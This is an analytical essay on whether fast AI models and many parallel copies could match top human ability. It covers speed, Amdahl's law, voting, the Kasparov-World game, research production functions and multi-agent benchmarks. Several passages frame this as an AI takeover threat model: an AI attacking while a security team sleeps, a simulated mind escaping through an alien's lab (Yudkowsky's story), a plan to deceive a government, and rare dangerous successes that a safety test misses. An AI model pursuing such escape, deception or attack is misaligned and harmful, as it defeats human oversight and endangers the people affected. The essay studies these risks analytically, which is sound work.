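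Whole tasks give a more sober comparison. At 50 tokens a second, the 100,000 to 1 million tokens that GPT-5 needed for software work that takes a person an hour would take it between 33 minutes and five and a half hours to write, so the model could be nearly twice as fast as the person or more than five times slower. At 750 tokens a second, the same work would take 2 to 22 minutes, which is about 3 to 27 times faster than the person. (The true times would be shorter if many of those tokens were text that the model reread.)

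Newer models need fewer tokens. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra used the fewest of any agent in its coding index. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* estimates that the model takes about 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, a test of everyday computer work, compared with about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also scores higher. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, it used its moves more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of levels. That result measures the number of moves, not the time taken, but a model that makes fewer unnecessary moves keeps more of its advantage in raw speed.

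A fairer measure would count only the thinking that affects the result. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) describes a survey by Zheng and Meister that does this for people. In typing, for example, it matters which key someone presses but not how hard. By this measure, people manage about 10 bits a second in tasks as different as typing, perception and memory. A model that writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning at 50 tokens a second and then picks one of two equally likely options produces one bit in 40 seconds. A chess player who spends ten minutes on a move would also score low, though, so the measure suits quick, practised tasks better than hard thinking.

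Premise 2 is therefore true of the best services now on sale, at least for tasks the models can do. But the speed multiple for finished work is probably well below the one in the table.

### The case for speed

The simplest advantage of a fast mind is that it can act before people have decided what to do. When one of OpenAI's systems fails, its engineers use the Cerebras version of GPT-5.6 Sol to read logs, look for the cause and help prepare a fix during the failure, though the engineers remain responsible for the decisions. An attacker could use the same speed to change tactics while the defenders were still working out what had happened. At 50 times human speed, an AI could do ten 40-hour weeks of human work in the eight hours that a security team sleeps.

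Large organisations are especially vulnerable to a fast opponent because they react more slowly than the people in them. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of someone stealing chewing gum from the American retailer Target. An employee can step in at once, but the company itself can only rely on procedures it worked out months or years earlier. A government would be similarly slow to respond to a fast opponent if its existing procedures did not fit the attack.

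In *Slow motion videos as AI risk intuition pumps*, AI researcher Andrew Critch describes using a film to help people imagine a large difference in speed. He shows them slow-motion footage of a station platform on which hardly anyone seems to move. He then asks them to picture AIs all over the world acting for one year at 10 million times human speed, which would be 10 million years to the AIs. Humans would seem to these AIs like plants or rocks. Critch tried the argument on about 30 people and showed the film to half of them. Those who saw it seemed to spend considerably more time thinking of their own ways for things to go wrong.

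That is some evidence that the film is persuasive, but the number is misleading. It comes from comparing a transistor, which can switch about a billion times a second, with a brain cell, which fires perhaps a hundred times a second. But a model needs an enormous number of transistor operations to write one token. To think 10 million times faster than a person, it would have to write about 84 million tokens a second, about 86,000 times as many as Kimi K2.6 writes on Cerebras chips.

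The film itself is much closer to reality. One commenter calculated from the frame rates that it was slowed only about 26 times. Cerebras services already exceed that speedup in tokens per second, though not reliably in finished work. Another commenter asked readers to imagine a war or a rivalry between two firms in which one side gets only four days a year. That side would be about 90 times slower than its opponent, a terrible handicap even if it kept its secrets much better.

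Yudkowsky had imagined a far more extreme case in a short story, *That Alien Message* (2008). Stars begin to flicker in a pattern, and humanity works out that the flickers are pictures from another universe with different physics. The pictures arrive about ten years apart. Generations of scientists analyse them and eventually understand the physics and the aliens sending them, who are not very intelligent. The humans turn out to be living in a simulation on the aliens' computer. They talk their way onto the alien internet and pay an alien to mix some vials that arrive by post, which produces tiny machines in the outside world. The whole process takes half a billion years for the humans but only three days for the aliens.

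The story shows how thinking time might make up for having almost no physical access to the world. But its humans have nearly every other advantage too. They have an average IQ of 140, are cleverer than the aliens, and work together as a whole civilisation. They also think about 60 billion times faster than the aliens. In three days, a mind with a speed multiple of 50 would have only five months of thinking time to achieve what they do.

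### Waiting for experiments, construction and people

In *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017), the writer Kevin Kelly rejects what he calls "thinkism", the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. No one could learn how the human body works just by reading the existing literature and thinking about it. Researchers have to run experiments, and experiments on living things take days, months or years because a cell's metabolism cannot be sped up. Even physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles unless someone built a collider.

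Kelly was writing about superhuman AI, but his objection seems stronger against an AI that is merely fast. A cleverer AI might need fewer experiments, whereas a fast one of ordinary ability might just design the usual ones sooner. Physical movement is also hard to speed up. A participant in the discussion of Critch's film pointed out that the energy needed rises with the square of the speed, so a drone moving 100 times faster would need at least 10,000 times the energy.

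Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the size of the problem. Suppose a share *p* of a project's time goes on thinking, and the thinking becomes *s* times faster while everything else stays the same. The whole project then becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

A 100-day project might consist of 80 days of thinking and 20 days of waiting for experiments, deliveries or replies. Thinking 50 times faster would cut the 80 days to 1.6, but the waiting would still take 20. The project would finish in 21.6 days, about 4.6 times faster. Even infinitely fast thinking could not make it more than 5 times faster, because the 20 days of waiting would remain.

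How much time faster thinking saves depends heavily on the kind of work. If a software project is 95% thinking and writing code and 5% waiting for tests to run, doing the first part 50 times faster makes the whole project about 14 times faster. In a laboratory project that is only 20% thinking, the same speedup saves about a fifth of the time. Pure mathematics may involve almost no waiting, so Kelly's objection has little force there. GPT-6 Astra, for example, recently helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart, where the previous record was 240.

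Even work done entirely on computers involves some waiting. Amodei says that the fast AIs he describes may have to wait for the software they use as well as for the physical world. OpenAI's researchers often start a batch of experiments in the evening and look at the results in the morning, and the company expects its fast service to allow several rounds in a working day. That is plausible if the model's own work takes up much of the night, or if the results are ready long before anyone looks at them. But a faster model won't shorten an experiment that needs eight hours on the chips.

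But Amdahl's law assumes that a project keeps the same proportions of thinking and waiting, and a fast thinker has good reason to change them. When thinking takes little time, it makes sense to do much more of it to save some waiting. Suppose the planners of the 100-day project do three times as much thinking and find a way to need only half as many experiments. The thinking would take a person 240 days, but at 50 times the speed it takes 4.8. With 10 days of waiting, the project finishes in 14.8 days, which is nearly 7 times as fast as the original and above the supposed limit of 5.

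Better experimental design is one way to reduce the number of experiments needed. If an effect has a thousand possible explanations, only one of them correct, and each experiment takes a week, testing them one at a time could take 19 years. If each experiment could rule out half of the remaining explanations, ten weeks would be enough. Real experiments seldom divide the possibilities this evenly, but researchers who had years to plan each one would presumably choose more informative experiments than researchers with a grant deadline.

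Simulation can also reduce the number of experiments. Kelly accepts that it helps researchers choose the most promising options, but he doubts that it can replace experiments. A simulation runs faster than the process it models only because it leaves something out, and researchers still have to check it against the real process, which takes as long as before.

Reusing old data avoids the wait. Yudkowsky argues that people extract only a tiny part of the information in their observations, and the humans in his story learn far more from the aliens' published experiments than the aliens did. He thinks a superintelligence watching video of a falling apple would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame. Even if that is true of a superintelligence, it is much less clear that an ordinary mind could do the same with more time. The story also gives Kelly some support. After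 ten years' work on the first picture, the scientists still have two leading theories. The second picture rules one out, and the third forces a major revision of the other.

These replies show that speed can shorten the wait but not eliminate it. Speed would help most with a cyberattack, which takes place almost entirely on computers. It would help much less with a plan that involves growing an organism, building a factory (as the Manhattan Project had to do) or persuading officials, because the AI would still have to wait for physical processes to finish or for people to reply.

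### Whether extra time makes up for ability

A common objection to arguments from speed is that thinking faster does not make a dull mind any smarter. Users can test this with current models by having the same model reason for longer and seeing whether it does better.

More thinking time improves a model's results, up to a point. GPT-6 Astra scores 43 on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, which combines tests of knowledge, coding, science and office work, when it spends an average of 3.1 minutes on a task. It scores 52 at 6.6 minutes, 55 at both 8 and 9.4 minutes, and 57 at 19.2 minutes, so the first rough doubling of time gains 9 points and the last gains only 2. Claude Fable 5.1 improves from 38 to 50 over its first four thinking settings, then falls to 49 at the highest. The pattern was similar a year earlier, when Artificial Analysis (2025) tested GPT-5 at four settings and got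 scores of 44, 64, 67 and 68. The highest setting used 23 times as many tokens as the lowest.

The index's average can obscure differences between types of questions. Some test whether a model knows a fact, and a model that never learned the fact is unlikely to work it out by reasoning for another ten minutes. Long reasoning may still help with the harder problems in coding or physics.

Extra reasoning time does not always let an older model match a newer one. OpenAI compared each model's best score at any reasoning setting on Terminal-Bench Science, which tests scientific work done on a computer. The older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 22.4%, and the newer one, GPT-6 Astra, scored 64.6%.

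A fast copy can also use its extra time to try again. On SRE-Bench, which tests whether models can work out what a program does without seeing its source code, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four. If it ran four times faster, it could make all four attempts in the time it now takes to make one. But GPT-6 Astra solved 88% on its first attempt, more than Sol solved in four. Repeated attempts are useful only if a person or an automatic test can tell which one succeeded.

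Extra thinking time can make up for lower ability in some kinds of work, so "a fast but dull mind is still dull" is too strong as a general claim. Time helps most when a problem breaks down into steps that the AI can manage and there is a way to check them, as in finding a fault in a program or searching thousands of documents for one detail. It helps much less when the AI lacks a necessary idea or gets no feedback when its judgement is bad. For example, a mediocre strategist given a month to think might produce a longer and more detailed version of the same mediocre plan.

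These tests involve minutes of reasoning, so they are weak evidence of what a copy could do with 50 years. A person of ordinary ability could master several professions in that time and end up far more capable. Current models can't normally learn in this way, because the numbers that make up a model stay fixed while it works. A copy retains only the text in front of it, and for GPT-6 Astra that is at most about a million tokens. At 750 tokens a second, a model would fill that space in 22 minutes. Fifty years of human thinking, at 240,000 tokens a working day, would fill it about 3,000 times. OpenAI has begun to let Astra keep notes when the space runs out and search through its earlier work. This helps it retrieve information, but doesn't yet match what a person learns from 50 years of experience.

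## Whether many ordinary minds can equal a great one

Premise 3 is that copies working together can match the best humans even though each copy falls short of them. This is true of some kinds of work but not others, depending on how the members of a group can combine their efforts. A thousand average translators will get through a library sooner than the best translator alive, because each can take a different book. But a thousand people who can each jump one metre cannot get over a two-metre bar, because the heights of their jumps don't add together.

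Many tasks, such as searching a large program for security flaws, split into parts that different workers can do separately. Greater numbers help a great deal with such tasks, though every part still has to be right. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026), a theoretical paper on how much human effort AI can save, shows how quickly small errors add up. If a worker gets each step of a 100-step job right 95% of the time, the whole job comes out right only 0.6% of the time. Extra copies can fix this if each step has a reliable test. With two copies independently trying every step, the job succeeds 78% of the time, and with three, 99%.

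Some tasks need only one success among many tries. A thief guessing the combination of a safe can fail many times and still succeed, as can a mathematician looking for a counterexample.

The hardest tasks for a group are those that need one mind to hold the whole problem. Suppose a design has ten parts and each affects all the others. One engineer who understands all ten can think about all 45 pairs. Two engineers who understand five different parts each can think about only 20 pairs, because neither understands both parts in any of the other 25. Forty-five engineers could take one pair each, but even that would fail if the design works only when all ten parts fit together. Bostrom doubts that an office full of hack writers could produce a great novel, which is this kind of task.

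### Trying many times

Let *p* be the chance that one try succeeds. If *n* tries are independent, the chance that they all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With a 1 in 32 chance per try, 32 tries give about a 64% chance of success, and 100 tries give 96%. A problem that an ordinary mind would solve once in a million attempts is practically beyond that mind, but a million such minds making one attempt each would have a 63% chance of solving it.

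If *p* is zero, no number of copies will succeed. A chess player who never considers giving up the queen will never find a win that depends on it, and neither will a million players with the same blind spot. In practice, zero is hard to tell from a very small number. If a copy succeeds at some dangerous task once in 1,000 tries, a safety test of 100 tries has about a 90% chance of missing it, but a million copies trying once each would succeed about a thousand times.

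The formula gives the chance that at least one answer is right, but someone still has to recognise which one. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews in which two researchers said the real bottleneck in research is telling good ideas from bad ones, since AI can easily produce large numbers of ideas. Another researcher said that most research ideas are mediocre and a few matter enormously.

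Large numbers of copies are much less useful without a reliable way to tell right answers from wrong ones. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is right, and a reviewer accepts every right answer but also 1% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, the reviewer would accept about one right answer and ten wrong ones. If a million copies gave one answer each, the reviewer would accept about 1,000 right answers and 10,000 wrong ones, so an accepted answer would still be right only about 9% of the time.

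Mathematics and programming suit large groups because a computer can often check the answer. A plan to deceive a government is much harder to check, since the only real test is to try it, and a failed attempt might alert the government. Having many minds helps much less when a plan can be tried only once.

### Copies make the same mistakes

The formula also assumes that the tries are independent, which is a poor assumption for copies of one model. A model might solve 1 in 32 of a large set of problems on a single try. If it has a 1 in 32 chance on every problem, it will solve 64% of them with 32 tries at each. If it always solves the same 1 in 32 problems and never solves the rest, 32 tries achieve no more than one. If it has a 1 in 16 chance on half of the problems and no chance on the others, it will solve about 44% with 32 tries at each.

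Copies of a real model give answers that overlap but are not identical, because the model chooses its words partly at random. *Does AI speed up research?* describes evidence that the overlap is large. As of March 2026, AI agents could find improvements to leading algorithms worth about a week of a professional's work, but running an agent twice did not give two weeks' worth. The essay compares the agent to an apple-picker who can reach only the low branches. Adding pickers of the same height clears those branches sooner but does not get the apples higher up.

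The same problem arises when copies vote. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, proved what is now called the jury theorem. If voters choose between two answers, and each independently has a better than even chance of being right, the chance that the majority is right rises toward certainty as the group grows. With voters who are right 60% of the time, a majority of 11 is right 75% of the time and a majority of 101 is right 98% of the time. But if each voter is right only 40% of the time, a majority of 101 is right 2% of the time, so a large group can be far worse than any member on a question that misleads most of them.

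If the voters are copies that always agree, a million of them are right 60% of the time, the same as one. With a moderate correlation of 0.2 between any two voters' answers, even a very large group is only about as informative as five independent voters, whose majority is right 68% of the time.

Phil Trammell, the head of economics at Epoch AI, suggests in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. Copies of today's models are much less varied than a human team of the same size, which Trammell calls a severe limitation. He doesn't expect it to be permanent, because developers can alter an artificial network far more easily than anyone can alter a brain, and could eventually train teams of AIs to think more differently from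 one another than people do.

### Kasparov against the World

A 1999 chess game is a well-known test of whether a crowd can match a great mind. Garry Kasparov, then world champion, played over the internet against a "World Team" that anyone could join. The team had a day to vote on each move. According to Michael Nielsen's essay *Kasparov versus the World*, about 50,000 people from more than 75 countries took part, with around 5,000 voting on a typical move. Many were weak players, and on one move 2.4% of the votes were for illegal moves.

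Kasparov won after 62 moves, but he said he had put more energy into the game than into any other in his career and often couldn't tell who was ahead. None of the strong players helping the World was as good as Kasparov. Nielsen argues that the World team played better than any of its members could have alone, and possibly better than anyone in history except Kasparov at his peak.

The voters had a lot of help. Microsoft, which ran the event, appointed four young experts who each recommended a move. Marko and Haworth (1999) estimate in *The Kasparov-World Match* that 90 to 95% of voters saw only these recommendations. The rest gathered on a bulletin board, where 10 to 20 regulars did much of the serious analysis. Irina Krush, a 15-year-old expert who was the US women's champion, collected the best ideas from the board and from several grandmasters. She put them in a public "analysis tree",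 a branching record of possible moves and replies, so that people didn't waste time on lines someone had already refuted. The World played every move she recommended from move 10 to move 50.

An earlier game suggests how much this organisation mattered. The former champion Anatoly Karpov easily beat an internet World Team that had no comparable system. Two games with different opponents don't prove much, but the crowd's average ability was presumably similar in both.

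Some commenters on Nielsen's essay thought the game was not really a victory for the crowd. One argued that Kasparov was playing Krush and a few grandmasters, and that everyone else either followed their advice or scattered votes over many silly moves. If half the voters choose at random among 30 legal moves, they add less than 2% of the total vote to each move, so any move the experts favour wins easily. The same commenter thought that three grandmasters clearly weaker than Kasparov could beat him if they analysed together at a day per move. Kasparov's speed and memory count for less at that pace, because anyone can consult books and try out moves on a real board. Krush gave more credit to the others, and her account of the game, *The Greatest Game in the History of Chess* (Krush and Regan, 1999), names the World Team as a contributor.

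Both sides may be right, because even in the commenters' version, a group of weaker players nearly held a stronger one. Krush's rating was 300 to 400 points below Kasparov's, a gap at which the weaker player would normally score only 9 to 15% of the points. But her group had people with different training and ideas, and copies of one model would lack some of that variety. The match was also only one game, and in chess both sides could use computers to check their ideas.

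The team's organisation failed towards the end. At move 51 an inferior move narrowly won the vote, and some people boasted they had cast fake votes for it. Microsoft replied that this was impossible, so one team member proved otherwise by producing 5% of the vote on a later move by himself. At move 52 the experts disagreed and a weaker move won. Marko and Haworth report that the position was probably still a draw until a mistake at move 54. A delayed email at move 58 then kept Krush's recommendation off the site, and the World chose a move that lost quickly. AI copies would be less likely to miss an email, but a group that decides by vote would still need protection from saboteurs.

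### The penalty for adding researchers

Chess is a game with fixed rules, and research is closer to the work that premise 3 needs. Economists often describe research with an "idea production function":

growth rate of technology = α × *S*^λ × *A*^−β

Here *S* is the number of researchers, *A* is the level of technology, and α is a constant. The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances. The exponent λ is the parallelization penalty, which measures how much researchers hinder one another as their number grows, for example by unknowingly doing the same work. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress if λ is 1, but less than doubles it if λ is below 1.

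| λ | Research input from 1,000 times as many researchers | From 1 million times as many |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 times | 1 million times |
| 0.75 | 178 times | 32,000 times |
| 0.5 | 32 times | 1,000 times |
| 0.1 | 2 times | 4 times |

If λ is 0.75, hiring a thousand times as many researchers is worth as much as making the original ones think 178 times faster. No one knows the right value. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) uses 0.75, following earlier work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, and cites some evidence that λ is above 0.5. *Review Report of Davidson on Takeoff Speeds 2023*, a critique of a model of AI progress, considers a value as low as 0.1, which would be a much larger penalty for adding researchers.

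The penalty may be milder for AIs than for people. A growing field of human research usually has to recruit less able people, since the most able tend to join first. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite an estimate that this explains about half of the apparent penalty. It wouldn't apply to copies of a model, which are all equally able. If removing that half raised λ from 0.75 to 0.875, a workforce a thousand times larger would multiply research input by about 420 instead of 178.

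The value of λ also affects whether it is better to run many slow copies or fewer fast ones. In an example from the *AI 2027* compute forecast, making each copy 30 times faster reduced the number of copies by a factor of 440. At λ = 0.75, having 440 times as many copies has the same effect as a 96-fold increase in speed, which is more than 30-fold, so the larger, slower group does more research. At λ = 0.5 it has the same effect as only a 21-fold increase, so the smaller, faster group does more. The two groups do the same amount of research at a λ of about 0.56, if neither has to wait for experiments.

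MacAskill and Moorhouse use the formula to ask whether AI could produce a century of technological progress in a decade. They calculate that total research effort would have to grow about 600-fold over the decade. In their conservative scenario, it grows fivefold every year, or about ten million times in all, which would give more than 300 years' worth of progress. To allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment, they then suppose that a century of progress in a decade needs a 10,000-fold increase. They still conclude that progress at least that fast is more likely than not.

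But their "research effort" includes better AIs as well as more of them, and they expect AI to surpass the best human researchers, so their forecast is weak evidence about AIs that never surpass those researchers. They count about ten million researchers worldwide. Adding 20 million AI copies of the same ability as these researchers would triple the workforce, and at λ = 0.75 progress would be about 2.3 times as fast. If all 20 million copies instead joined a single field of 10,000 people, that field would progress about 300 times as fast by the same formula.

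That last number is unreliable because the formula comes from periods when the number of researchers grew fairly slowly. The effective number of researchers worldwide grew only about 20-fold between 1930 and 2020.

### A ceiling on useful researchers

Even with a λ of 0.1, research can go arbitrarily fast under the formula, given enough researchers. Trammell finds this implausible. In his article for Epoch AI and the accompanying paper, *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*, he argues that there is a limit to how many researchers can be useful at all at any given time.

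He first distinguishes goods from ideas. A firm that doubles its workers, machines and land can make at least twice as much by doing everything twice. But if two research teams do the same work, the second copy of the paper or blueprint is worth almost nothing. Extra researchers help only if they can do different useful work at the same time and have some way to combine the results.

Trammell gives the example of a robot factory that wants to become more productive. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because someone has to identify possible improvements, build them and test them, probably several times. Better tools could change this. For instance, an accurate simulator of the production line would let engineers test many improvements at once.

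He calls such tools "parallelization technology". If *P* is the number of researchers that current tools and methods can use at once, the effective number of researchers is

min(*S*, *P*).

If a project has a million researchers but only enough tools for 10,000, the other 990,000 add nothing, whereas under an ordinary penalty each of them would add a little.

Trammell gives two reasons why *P* is limited in AI research. First, experiments take time because many of their calculations depend on the results of earlier ones. More chips let researchers run more experiments at once, but don't make any single experiment shorter. Second, researchers have to divide up the promising directions, avoid repeating one another's work, learn from the results and combine them. They can't avoid these limits by testing every possible model at once. Even if each of a model's ten trillion parameters could only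 be 0 or 1, there would be 2 to the power of ten trillion possible models, far too many to store, let alone test.

Over a longer period, the outcome depends on how quickly *P* grows. If *P* keeps up with the number of researchers, the usual forecasts of explosive progress are unaffected. If it grows faster than technology in general but more slowly than the number of researchers, progress is still explosive, but slower. If *P* can sustain only ordinary exponential growth, automating research may raise the growth rate once without making it keep accelerating. Trammell thinks that automation will probably still cause a technological explosion, but he criticizes forecasters for leaving out *P*, which hardly anyone has tried to measure.

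Trammell suggests measuring this by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and seeing how much each group achieves in a fixed time. He also suggests studying past improvements to find out whether researchers could have discovered them simultaneously or needed one to find the next.

MacAskill and Moorhouse credit Trammell with a version of their model in which researchers do the easily divided work first, so every tenfold increase in their number adds the same amount to growth. If ideas did not get harder to find, ten million times as many researchers would then speed up progress only about 13-fold, compared with 178,000-fold with λ = 0.75. They admit that under Trammell's version the case for a century of progress in a decade "no longer seems clear".

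*From AGI to ASI* (2026) is more optimistic about the value of numbers. It calls it a strong assumption that hundreds of thousands or millions of artificial researchers would have a negligible effect on research, so it expects the growing difficulty of finding new ideas to be perhaps only a minor friction. Chan and colleagues point out that AI progress would probably slow dramatically with a tenth as many human researchers. Both points seem right, but they show only that today's fields could use more people, not whether extra researchers would stop helping at twice the current number or at a million times that number.

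A more important reply here is that a ceiling is a serious problem for forecasts in which the economy accelerates for decades, but a single dangerous project needs far less than that. If a project can use only 10,000 competent workers, most of a developer's copies are surplus to it, but 10,000 workers who never sleep and cost a few dollars an hour are still a formidable staff.

Copies are also limited by the tasks that none of them can do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models AI research with separate terms for the number of AI researchers and what they can do. In this model, growth slows if AI researchers become more numerous but not more capable, because humans still have to do the tasks the AIs can't, and there are too few humans to keep up.

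### More scientists and great discoveries

People disagree about whether the history of science shows that adding ordinary researchers produces more great work. In the *Superintelligence 5* discussion, a participant, Phil Goetz, argued that the number of people hardly matters. Europe produced Newton with fewer than 200 million people in 1700, and Athens produced Aristotle with perhaps a few hundred intellectuals. Goetz counted the discoveries in four lists of major scientific and technical advances and found that discoveries per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. He guessed that the number of scientists had grown by about the same factor, which would mean that the total number of great discoveries had stayed roughly constant.

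Goetz blamed the way science is organised. He said that scientists can read only so many papers, so a larger field produces more work that nobody notices. He also said that a few papers get most of the citations, largely because people cite what others have already cited.

Others in the discussion thought that earlier scientists had made the easy discoveries. A physicist who works on graphene, a one-atom-thick sheet of carbon, said that the field's first experiments, which won a Nobel Prize, involved putting a sheet on a base and attaching a few wires. Not many years later, a publishable experiment required stacking several perfectly clean layers and placing wires on them very precisely. Goetz's theory seems to imply that science would keep its current pace if it shrank to its size in the 1700s, but the physicist doubted this.

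Goetz's figures can't settle this, because a list of great advances has room for only so many entries per century, however many there were, and he guessed the number of scientists from the number of journals. Both explanations probably contain some truth. If the easy discoveries are gone, a large population of copies would face the same harder problems as everyone else. But if progress is slow because scientists can't keep up with one another's work, copies may have an advantage, since they can read far more than people can.

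Ganguli, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Spreading Out Across Expanding Idea Space*, suggest another reason why headcount is a poor guide. In their model, inventors spread out into new areas, where their inventions are more valuable but harder for others to learn from. They attribute about 40% of the long-run fall in US research productivity to this and related effects, and conclude that inventors' positions relative to one another matter as much for growth as their number. Copies of one model all start in the same position, so an organiser would have to assign them to different areas.

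Copies may be good at dividing up work in this way. A new copy can start with everything an experienced one has written down, including its code and the results of its failed experiments, while a new human colleague might need years of training. Trammell expects that switching from human to AI researchers will bring a large one-time increase in the number who can usefully work together. Copies can also specialise by reading different material or getting further training in different subjects. *Predicting Multi-Agent Specialization via Task Parallelizability* (Mieczkowski, Mon-Williams and colleagues, 2025) proposes that how easily agents can do a task in parallel predicts whether they will specialise.

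Copies of an AI that read all of one another's notes will waste less effort, but they will also tend to adopt the same assumptions, which makes their repeated tries and votes less useful. A sensible organiser might keep several groups apart until each has reached its own conclusion, accepting some duplicated work in exchange for more independent answers.

Better AI may not lead to larger teams. Fourie notes in *AI and the Research Team* that AI use is generally associated with larger research teams, but that individuals working with AI now produce research-grade results in mathematics. He explains this with a model in which AI first makes it cheaper to run a big laboratory and later takes over the work of its members.

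### Whether insight has to come one step at a time

Liang goes further than Trammell and argues that extra copies don't help at all with the most original part of research. Each breakthrough depends on understanding the one before, so a thousand researchers cannot work on the next thousand breakthroughs at once. A faster mind still helps, because it gets through each step sooner.

On this view, a "country of geniuses" would work best as a small group of thinkers directing a very large staff. If 90% of scientific work is routine and 10% is this kind of insight, then by Amdahl's law even unlimited help with the routine part would make science only ten times faster. Liang thinks this explains why Amodei has predicted that AI could compress a century of biology into 5 to 10 years but not 5 to 10 months.

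Liang's model describes people using AI. It divides a task into decisions, some of which are "novel", meaning that the AI cannot predict what the person wants. The person has to make those decisions, so human effort grows in proportion to the size of the task. Liang describes this result as little more than bookkeeping, since the assumptions already contain it. An AI that pursues its own goals doesn't need to ask a person what they want, and Liang places that case outside the model. The model therefore doesn't really establish that insight is serial for AIs too, a separate claim that rests mostly on the idea that discoveries build on one another.

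That idea is plausible, but researchers can search for the next step in parallel even if the steps have to come in order. Suppose a research group has a 10% chance of finding the next step in any given year. With ten such groups working independently, the chance that at least one finds it that year is about 65%. Goetz made a similar observation about James Watson and Francis Crick, who were racing people all over the world to find the structure of DNA. He thought that if they had failed, someone else with the right tools would have found it within months. Greater numbers can therefore shorten the search for each step, but not the time it takes to understand one step before starting the next.

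Liang says the model is most likely to fail if an AI can learn during a task. An AI that learned what it needed as it worked would face fewer and fewer novel decisions. Copies that shared what they learned might learn faster than a single copy could, although current AIs cannot update themselves in this way as they work.

The limit Liang describes applies only to new knowledge. Using what people already know is mostly routine work, which is easy to divide among copies. Liang's examples are turning known biology into weapons, carrying out known kinds of cyberattack and manipulating people by familiar methods. AI could be "terrifyingly effective at exploiting everything humanity has already discovered" and still be mediocre at original research. To cause such harm, the copies would only have to follow and adapt published research and fill in any practical details it leaves out.

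## What large teams of AI agents have achieved so far

Companies now often put several AI agents to work on one task, so premise 3 no longer rests only on theory and a chess game. The most useful tests give the same task to a team and to a single copy of the same model. If the team merely finishes sooner, the extra agents have achieved no more than a faster single copy would have. To support premise 3, a team must succeed at a task where a single copy would fail however long it worked.

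### One agent against a small team

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, first alone and then in teams of up to four agents. They organised the teams in four ways. In an independent team, the agents worked without contact and a final step joined their answers. A centralised team had a coordinator who handed out the work and checked it. In a decentralised team, the agents debated with one another. A hybrid team had a coordinator and some direct contact between the other agents.

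| Tasks | Success of one agent | Success of the best team | Type of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | Centralised |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% | Decentralised |
| Searching the web | 31.8% | 34.7% | Decentralised |
| Command-line computer work | 34.4% | 35.0% | Independent |
| Fixing faults in software | 52.2% | 51.1% | Hybrid |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% | Hybrid |

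The differences of about one percentage point mean little, especially since the command-line and software tests used only 20 tasks each. The results for finance and Minecraft are much clearer. A question about a merger splits into news about regulators, company filings and the effect on operations, and three agents can research these at the same time. In Minecraft, each step depends on the one before. A single agent could make a stone wall in three moves by looking up the recipe, placing the stone and crafting the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although the recipe took only a moment to look up and every agent could already see the inventory. The worst Minecraft teams, whose members worked independently, succeeded only 17% of the time.

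Across all the tests, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents on average, but that figure combines large gains in finance with losses almost everywhere else. Without the finance tasks, teams did about 15% worse on average.

Teams also tended to do worse once a single agent could complete more than about 45% of the tasks, presumably because fewer failures were left to fix. The office tasks were an exception. If the pattern holds generally, better models will gain less from working in small teams.

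Kim and colleagues report that teamwork adds an overhead of between 58% for independent teams and 515% for hybrid ones. They describe this overhead as extra tokens, but it seems to be extra turns. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026), a follow-up study, reports that centralised teams took 27.7 turns per task and single agents took 7.2. That is 285% more, the same figure Kim and colleagues give as the overhead for centralised teams. Centralised teams and single agents both used about 4,800 reasoning tokens per task on average, so the teams had fewer for each turn. The follow-up study sets a firm token limit for every task, whereas the original seems only to have matched the averages.

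In the original study, Kim and colleagues estimate that independent teams amplify errors 17.2-fold and centralised teams only 4.4-fold, because a coordinator catches some mistakes before they reach the final answer. These figures measure the extra work that coordination failures cause, not the number of wrong answers. Independent teams failed 63% of tasks on average, compared with 53% for single agents, or about 1.2 times as many. The final step also joined the independent agents' answers without comparing them or taking a vote, so this was a poor test of what many separate attempts can achieve.

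*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) also found that single agents matched or beat teams on questions that require linking several facts, when both could use the same number of tokens for reasoning. An agent in a team has to summarise its findings for the others, which can lose information but cannot add any. Messages also use tokens. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) counts a 1,000-token message as about 2,000 tokens, because one agent writes it and another reads it. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that teams building web applications used the fewest tokens per agent when they had about eight agents, and more when they were larger, but this does not measure how good the applications were.

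Comparing a team with a single agent on an equal budget makes sense for a company deciding how to spend its money, but it is a stricter test than premise 3 requires. It would be enough for 10,000 agents to solve a problem that one agent never could, even if this were extremely expensive, because anyone with millions of spare copies could waste most of them.

Ramez Naam argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that adding agents makes many tasks faster, but that the gains on harder problems shrink very quickly and may stop altogether. He compares experiments with forecasts for only 100 agents, then extrapolates to a billion, and he says there is less experimental data than he would like.

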